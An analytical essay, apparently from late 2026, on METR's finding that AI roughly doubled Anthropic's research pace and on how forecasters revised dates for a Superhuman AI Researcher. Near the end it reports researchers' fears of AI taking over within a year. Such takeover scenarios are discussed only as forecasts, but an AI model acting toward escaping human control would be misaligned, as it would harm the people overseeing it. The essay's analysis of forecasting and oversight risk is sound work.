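On 5 November 2026 METR, which produces the time-horizon measurements, estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. Five days later the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Lifland wrote, in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, that his median for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) had moved from about 2030 to 2027. The biggest reason was METR's report, from which Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

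### How METR measured the speed-up

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and staff numbers, the code researchers produced and the amount they spent on running AI agents. METR also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive.

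The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score for each model. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This estimate partly depends on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three recent unreleased models, the last of which finished training in September or October. The estimate was 1.7 in Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model and rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, when Anthropic released Mythos, and otherwise no change in the trend.

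The estimated speedup also depends on the choice of October 2025 as the breakpoint. If analysts pick a date because the line appears to bend there, they will tend to overestimate the bend, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that. METR also cautions that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was 20 percent below its normal rate, the current rate would be only about 1.5 times normal.

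METR's overall judgement allowed a wider range than the confidence interval. It thought the true speed-up was around 2 but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3, and it limited the claim to well-specified tasks. According to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German copy of METR's text, the team still disagreed after seeing the evidence. METR had also considered a large speed-up unlikely, so it can't easily be accused of finding what it expected. Research gets harder as the easy improvements run out, and progress depends so heavily on computing power that other inputs would have to grow enormously to double the pace.

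### How much of it came from AI

METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration in October 2026. It thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode, that METR thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, but didn't think they could explain why it had lasted.

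That argument is reasonable, but it works by elimination, so it could be wrong if METR underestimated several other causes. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 percent from the public version. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam summarizes a rival explanation from economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They leave open how much of the acceleration came from AI. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, which a company can do quickly by repeating what others have already worked out. But catching up doesn't explain the latest gains well if, as Rodriguez says, Anthropic's unreleased models are already better than anything on the market.

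METR also had informal Slack polls of Anthropic's employees. Users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what employees had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speed-up doesn't carry over to the whole company. For example, a programmer who finishes a day and a half of work in an hour may still wait a week for an experiment to run.

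The interviews were more useful because they showed how people used AI. Staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting them and made few fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that these would soon matter more. METR saw no obstacle that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the project.

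### What Anthropic removed and what it had already said

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose the removals and say whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR did so, and said that readers would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

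Anthropic's agreement with METR's report adds little evidence, since METR used Anthropic's data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that METR takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to models, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public later that month. A company about to go public might welcome a report of rapid progress, but it might also fear one that made its products look dangerous.

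In its report, METR tested a claim that Anthropic had made in August. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

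METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought that they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and that the public report had understated the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

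The phrase "not yet by a factor of 2" is a poor guide for forecasters because it is true of both 1.1 and 1.97. A reader who assumed 1.2 in August would have been badly surprised in November, but one who assumed 1.9 would not. Anthropic could have prevented much of this confusion by publishing its central estimate and a range.

### Why the AI Futures Project used 1.7

METR's figure of 2 describes all of Anthropic's acceleration. To compare it with their own forecasts, Lifland and colleagues needed the part due to AI, which they put at 1.7. METR's numbers give roughly that result in two ways. If the pace is 1.9 times normal and AI supplies 80 percent of the excess over 1, then

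1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

If we instead take AI's 80 percent share of the growth factor on a logarithmic scale, a pace of 2 still gives about 1.7, because 2 to the power 0.8 is 1.74. Applying the same share to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives about 1.2 to 2.5. The share is also uncertain. If AI supplied only 55 percent of the excess over 1, a pace of 1.9 would fall to about 1.5 from AI alone.

This 1.7 is separate from the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 document, which was an estimate of the whole acceleration. It also differs from research labour uplift, the speed-up of the researchers' own work. If doubling research labour with the same computers makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, AI would have to make researchers 2.9 times as productive to make progress 1.7 times as fast. By the same calculation, the labour uplift of 1.7 that Greenblatt privately estimated in the summer would make progress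 only 1.3 times as fast. Mowshowitz says Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of between 1.15 and 1.3 this year.

Lifland and colleagues had last published forecasts less than three months before. Their model's most aggressive distribution, based on Kokotajlo's inputs, put the chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 in November 2026 at less than 4 percent.

### From a speed-up to a date

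Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | Date for SAR | What it takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating research taste | July or September 2027 | The recent pace continues without accelerating |
| Extrapolating labour uplift | Mid-2028 | Employees' reports are accurate |
| Extrapolating Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | Automation causes no further speed-up |
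| Research uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | Each point keeps adding more uplift than the last |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Better software alone can sustain an explosion in progress |
| AI Futures Model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 | METR's estimate of AI's contribution is correct |

Research taste is the ability to choose which experiments are worth running. In this method, the forecasters ask when AI's taste will be good enough for SAR if it keeps improving at the recent rate. The two dates differ because only one allows for uncertainty in the inputs. The forecasters call the method a simplified version of their full model, so its result isn't an independent check on that model.

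The labour method gives the latest date, although it uses employees' reports, which the forecasters think may be too high. They also think growth may be faster than the steady exponential the method assumes. If they are right about both, the first error makes the date too early and the second makes it too late.

Forecasts based on Anthropic's automation data depend heavily on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate them. The company rates its research work from AL0, where AI has no part, to AL5, where AI works fully autonomously. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share at AL4, where AI does most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight, rose from below 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. That share would reach 90 percent in late 2027 if it followed a straight line, or in early 2027 if it followed an S-shaped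 curve, which rises fastest in the middle.

But 90 percent at AL4 still wouldn't be SAR, because people would be supervising the work and doing the rest. Anthropic said that no area it measured had reached full autonomy, and it acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to rate work done by AI. The last few tasks may be the hardest to automate, and six months of data on easier tasks can't show how long the last ones will take. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the same data that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of the year.

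The method based on the capabilities index extends a recent trend in which each extra point has increased research uplift by more than the one before. If employees' reports from a year ago are right, this gives December 2027. If AI was hardly helping a year ago, the whole speed-up must have happened in the past 12 months, so the trend is steeper and gives July 2027.

Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if AI can keep accelerating its own software research without faster growth in hardware. Many sceptics dispute that assumption, so the model adds little for anyone who doesn't share it.

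These six methods are not independent, because most of them rely on Anthropic's index, its automation ratings or its employees' reports. If the company's progress on benchmarks overstates its progress in research, several of the dates would be too early for the same reason.

### Filtering the model's runs

The AI Futures Model produces many simulated futures, each with different values for the uncertain inputs. Lifland and colleagues kept the model as it was and selected the runs that matched METR's estimate. In Kokotajlo's August forecast, the chance of reaching a speed-up of 1.7 by November was below 4%. In the selected runs, the median date for SAR was February 2027, three months after they published the result.

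When a model gives an outcome a very low probability, the runs that reach it often do so in an extreme way. In these runs, the speed-up had tended to grow very suddenly. Lifland and colleagues found this when they added a second condition, that AI had been speeding up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May. The predicted dates moved later because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months was slower than in a typical run that met only the November condition.

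In the median selected run, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. But METR heard that AI was mainly assisting people, and according to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. An AI with median taste might still be unable to make those contributions, but the discrepancy is a reason to put less weight on February.

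Filtering works well if the model is basically right and only its inputs are uncertain, but if the model is wrong, filtering may select runs that match METR's figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues suspected the model was wrong and tried changing its inputs and structure, but they reached no strong conclusions about what had failed. They also warned that they had written the post quickly and that it might contain modelling errors, though they thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

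### How large an update the report could justify

Suppose a forecaster gives a 4 percent chance that AI is speeding up progress by at least 1.7. METR then publishes a report that is six times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the forecaster multiplies the odds by six:

4/96 × 6 = 24/96, or a probability of 20 percent

The forecaster should take the report seriously but still think it is probably wrong. To raise the probability of a real speed-up to 50 percent, the report would have to be 24 times as likely to appear if the speed-up is real as if it is not.

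The factor of six is invented, but a very large factor would be hard to defend for the public version alone, because METR's staff disagreed with each other, the 80 percent was a guess, and readers can't inspect the best evidence. METR's staff saw that evidence, so they could reasonably be more confident. A reader who trusts their judgement can be somewhat more confident too, but should allow for the chance that Anthropic's data misled the staff.

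The other way to justify a larger move is to decide that 4 percent was too low from the start. It came from a model, and models of AI progress have been wrong before. Suppose the forecaster thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the model is badly wrong, and that a better one would give a 25 percent chance of such a speed-up. The starting probability is then

0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 25 = 10.3 percent

The same report raises this to 41 percent, twice the earlier result.

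The date of SAR is what matters for the forecast. Suppose there is a 75 percent chance of SAR by the end of 2027 if the speed-up is real and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. A forecaster who is 20 percent sure of the speed-up should then give SAR by that date a 27 percent chance, and one who is 41 percent sure should give it 40 percent. To think SAR more likely than not by the end of 2027, a forecaster needs to be about 58 percent sure of the speed-up. A forecaster who started at 4 percent would reach that level only after a report that was 34 times as likely if the speed-up is real as if it isn't, and one who started at 10.3 percent would need a report 12 times as likely.

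Lifland and colleagues took METR's estimate as given in their filtering. They still relied on the August probabilities, though their search for errors in the model shows that they no longer trusted them. They also used other evidence, such as Anthropic's automation levels, but METR's assessment influenced them most. All of them came to think SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

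That conclusion is defensible, but it requires more confidence in METR's 1.7 than the public evidence alone supports. Extrapolating research taste reduces the problem somewhat, because the extrapolation depends on how fast AI is improving, not on how much of the improvement AI caused. If Imas and Garicano are right about spending, progress could continue at the recent pace as long as spending keeps growing, but it wouldn't speed itself up in the way the full model assumes.

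Lifland moved his forecast by about three years and Kokotajlo moved his less, because Kokotajlo had already given SAR a 50 percent chance before 2029. This pattern is sensible, since strong shared evidence should bring two forecasters closer together, but it would also appear if both had overreacted to the same report.

### Evidence that pointed the other way

Anthropic's public statements were the most obvious contrary evidence before November, but they conflict with METR's report less than they seem to. In August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet made research twice as fast, which is consistent with a speed-up of 1.7 due to AI. In September, according to Mowshowitz, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. Someone who had used that figure would have raised their 4 percent estimate before METR published its report.

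Naam's evidence is a more serious challenge. In September, OpenAI released monthly data for January through July on how well AI handled tasks of different lengths inside the company, and in November it published a longer, more detailed series. Google released similar data for one period with Gemini 4 Argon. Naam used these data to estimate task lengths for real work at the two companies, and both estimates are well under half an hour. The METR time horizons implied by the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are 33 times as long as Naam's estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for Google.

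A gap of that size is five to five and a half doublings. If performance on real work doubled every four months, as Kokotajlo assumed for benchmarks in April, it would reach today's benchmark level in less than two years. Naam's more important finding is that it isn't growing that fast. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI could do at 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend, so the gap widened.

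METR and Naam could both be right. AI that reliably does only short tasks can still speed up a company a great deal if its researchers give it thousands a day, which fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI assistance. But SAR has to choose and carry out whole research projects without human help, and slow progress on long, messy tasks is direct evidence about that ability. METR also warned that Anthropic's index might exaggerate the acceleration because it favours tasks with easily verified answers.

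Naam's data come from OpenAI and Google, but METR's report covers only Anthropic. Anthropic may have moved ahead in ways the other companies' data don't capture. Naam complains that nobody can check this, because Anthropic removed the most persuasive evidence from METR's report and hasn't released comparable figures.

Forecasters who respond symmetrically to evidence would move their dates later in response to Naam's, by as much as its strength justifies. Neither Lifland and colleagues nor Mowshowitz moved their dates later in November. OpenAI's first set of figures and Google's were public before the AI Futures Project's update, but OpenAI's newer series came out only that month. A forecaster who weighed all the evidence together might also have moved their date earlier by less than METR's report alone would suggest, and the final date would not show this.

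The revisions would be easier to judge if the forecasters had said beforehand how a report of no speed-up would change their dates. Greenblatt's written commitments covered AI's progress through June, not METR's investigation. The August model gives only an indirect answer. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 30 percent chance by the end of 2027, sees a 4 percent chance that METR will find a large speed-up, and would go to 70 percent if it did. For the expected forecast to stay at 30 percent, the forecast must average 28.3 percent across all other results. A disappointing report should then have lowered the forecast by less than two points, which almost nobody would have noticed.

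By November, though, a 4 percent chance of such a finding was too low for anyone who had read Anthropic's September figure. If the forecaster thought the chance was 30 percent, a disappointing report from METR should have more than halved their probability of SAR by the end of 2027, to about 13 percent. People who revised their forecasts a lot in November, but would have barely changed them after a disappointing report, can defend that only if they had considered the finding very unlikely.

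### Overdue corrections and overreaction

Mowshowitz changed his own views only slightly and was surprised that so many people found the report surprising. He thought a major revision in November was probably wise but also a sign of an earlier mistake. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that AI was speeding up their research, and he asked what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic.

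This is Carlsmith's point about predictable revisions, and it applies to anyone who had believed the companies but waited for METR before changing a forecast. It applies less to people who had doubted them, because AI companies have reasons to exaggerate and outside confirmation is therefore new evidence. Suppose a company's claim of a large speed-up doubles the odds, and METR's report then multiplies them by six. The 4 percent would rise first to 8 percent and then to 33 percent, so most of the revision should come after METR's report. Since METR relied on the company's data, the second increase should probably be somewhat smaller.

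Mowshowitz also worried that some people were now treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He put the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to SAR existed by the end of 2028, even with no effort to slow down. He pointed out that when progress is exponential, small differences in the rate can shift a date a great deal. He thought people should prepare for 2027 and also have plans that still work if nothing decisive happens that year.

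Others were more alarmed. Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within three to 12 months. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thought AI might take over within six to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Christiano's opinion adds some evidence, but he was responding to the same report as everyone else, and a warning that something might happen within a year is not a median forecast of when it will.

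On 20 November METR published further results, based on publicly available models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. If tests become too easy to tell strong models apart, forecasters will depend more on surveys, company data and judgement, which were the weakest parts of the evidence in November.

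The remaining disagreement between Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project is smaller than their difference in tone suggests. Suppose Mowshowitz gives SAR in 2027 a 40 percent chance and Lifland gives it 65 percent. If SAR arrives that year, Lifland will have given that outcome 1.6 times the probability Mowshowitz did. If it doesn't arrive and nobody has slowed development, Mowshowitz will have given that outcome 1.7 times the probability Lifland did. Neither result would be enough to show which of them had interpreted METR's report better.
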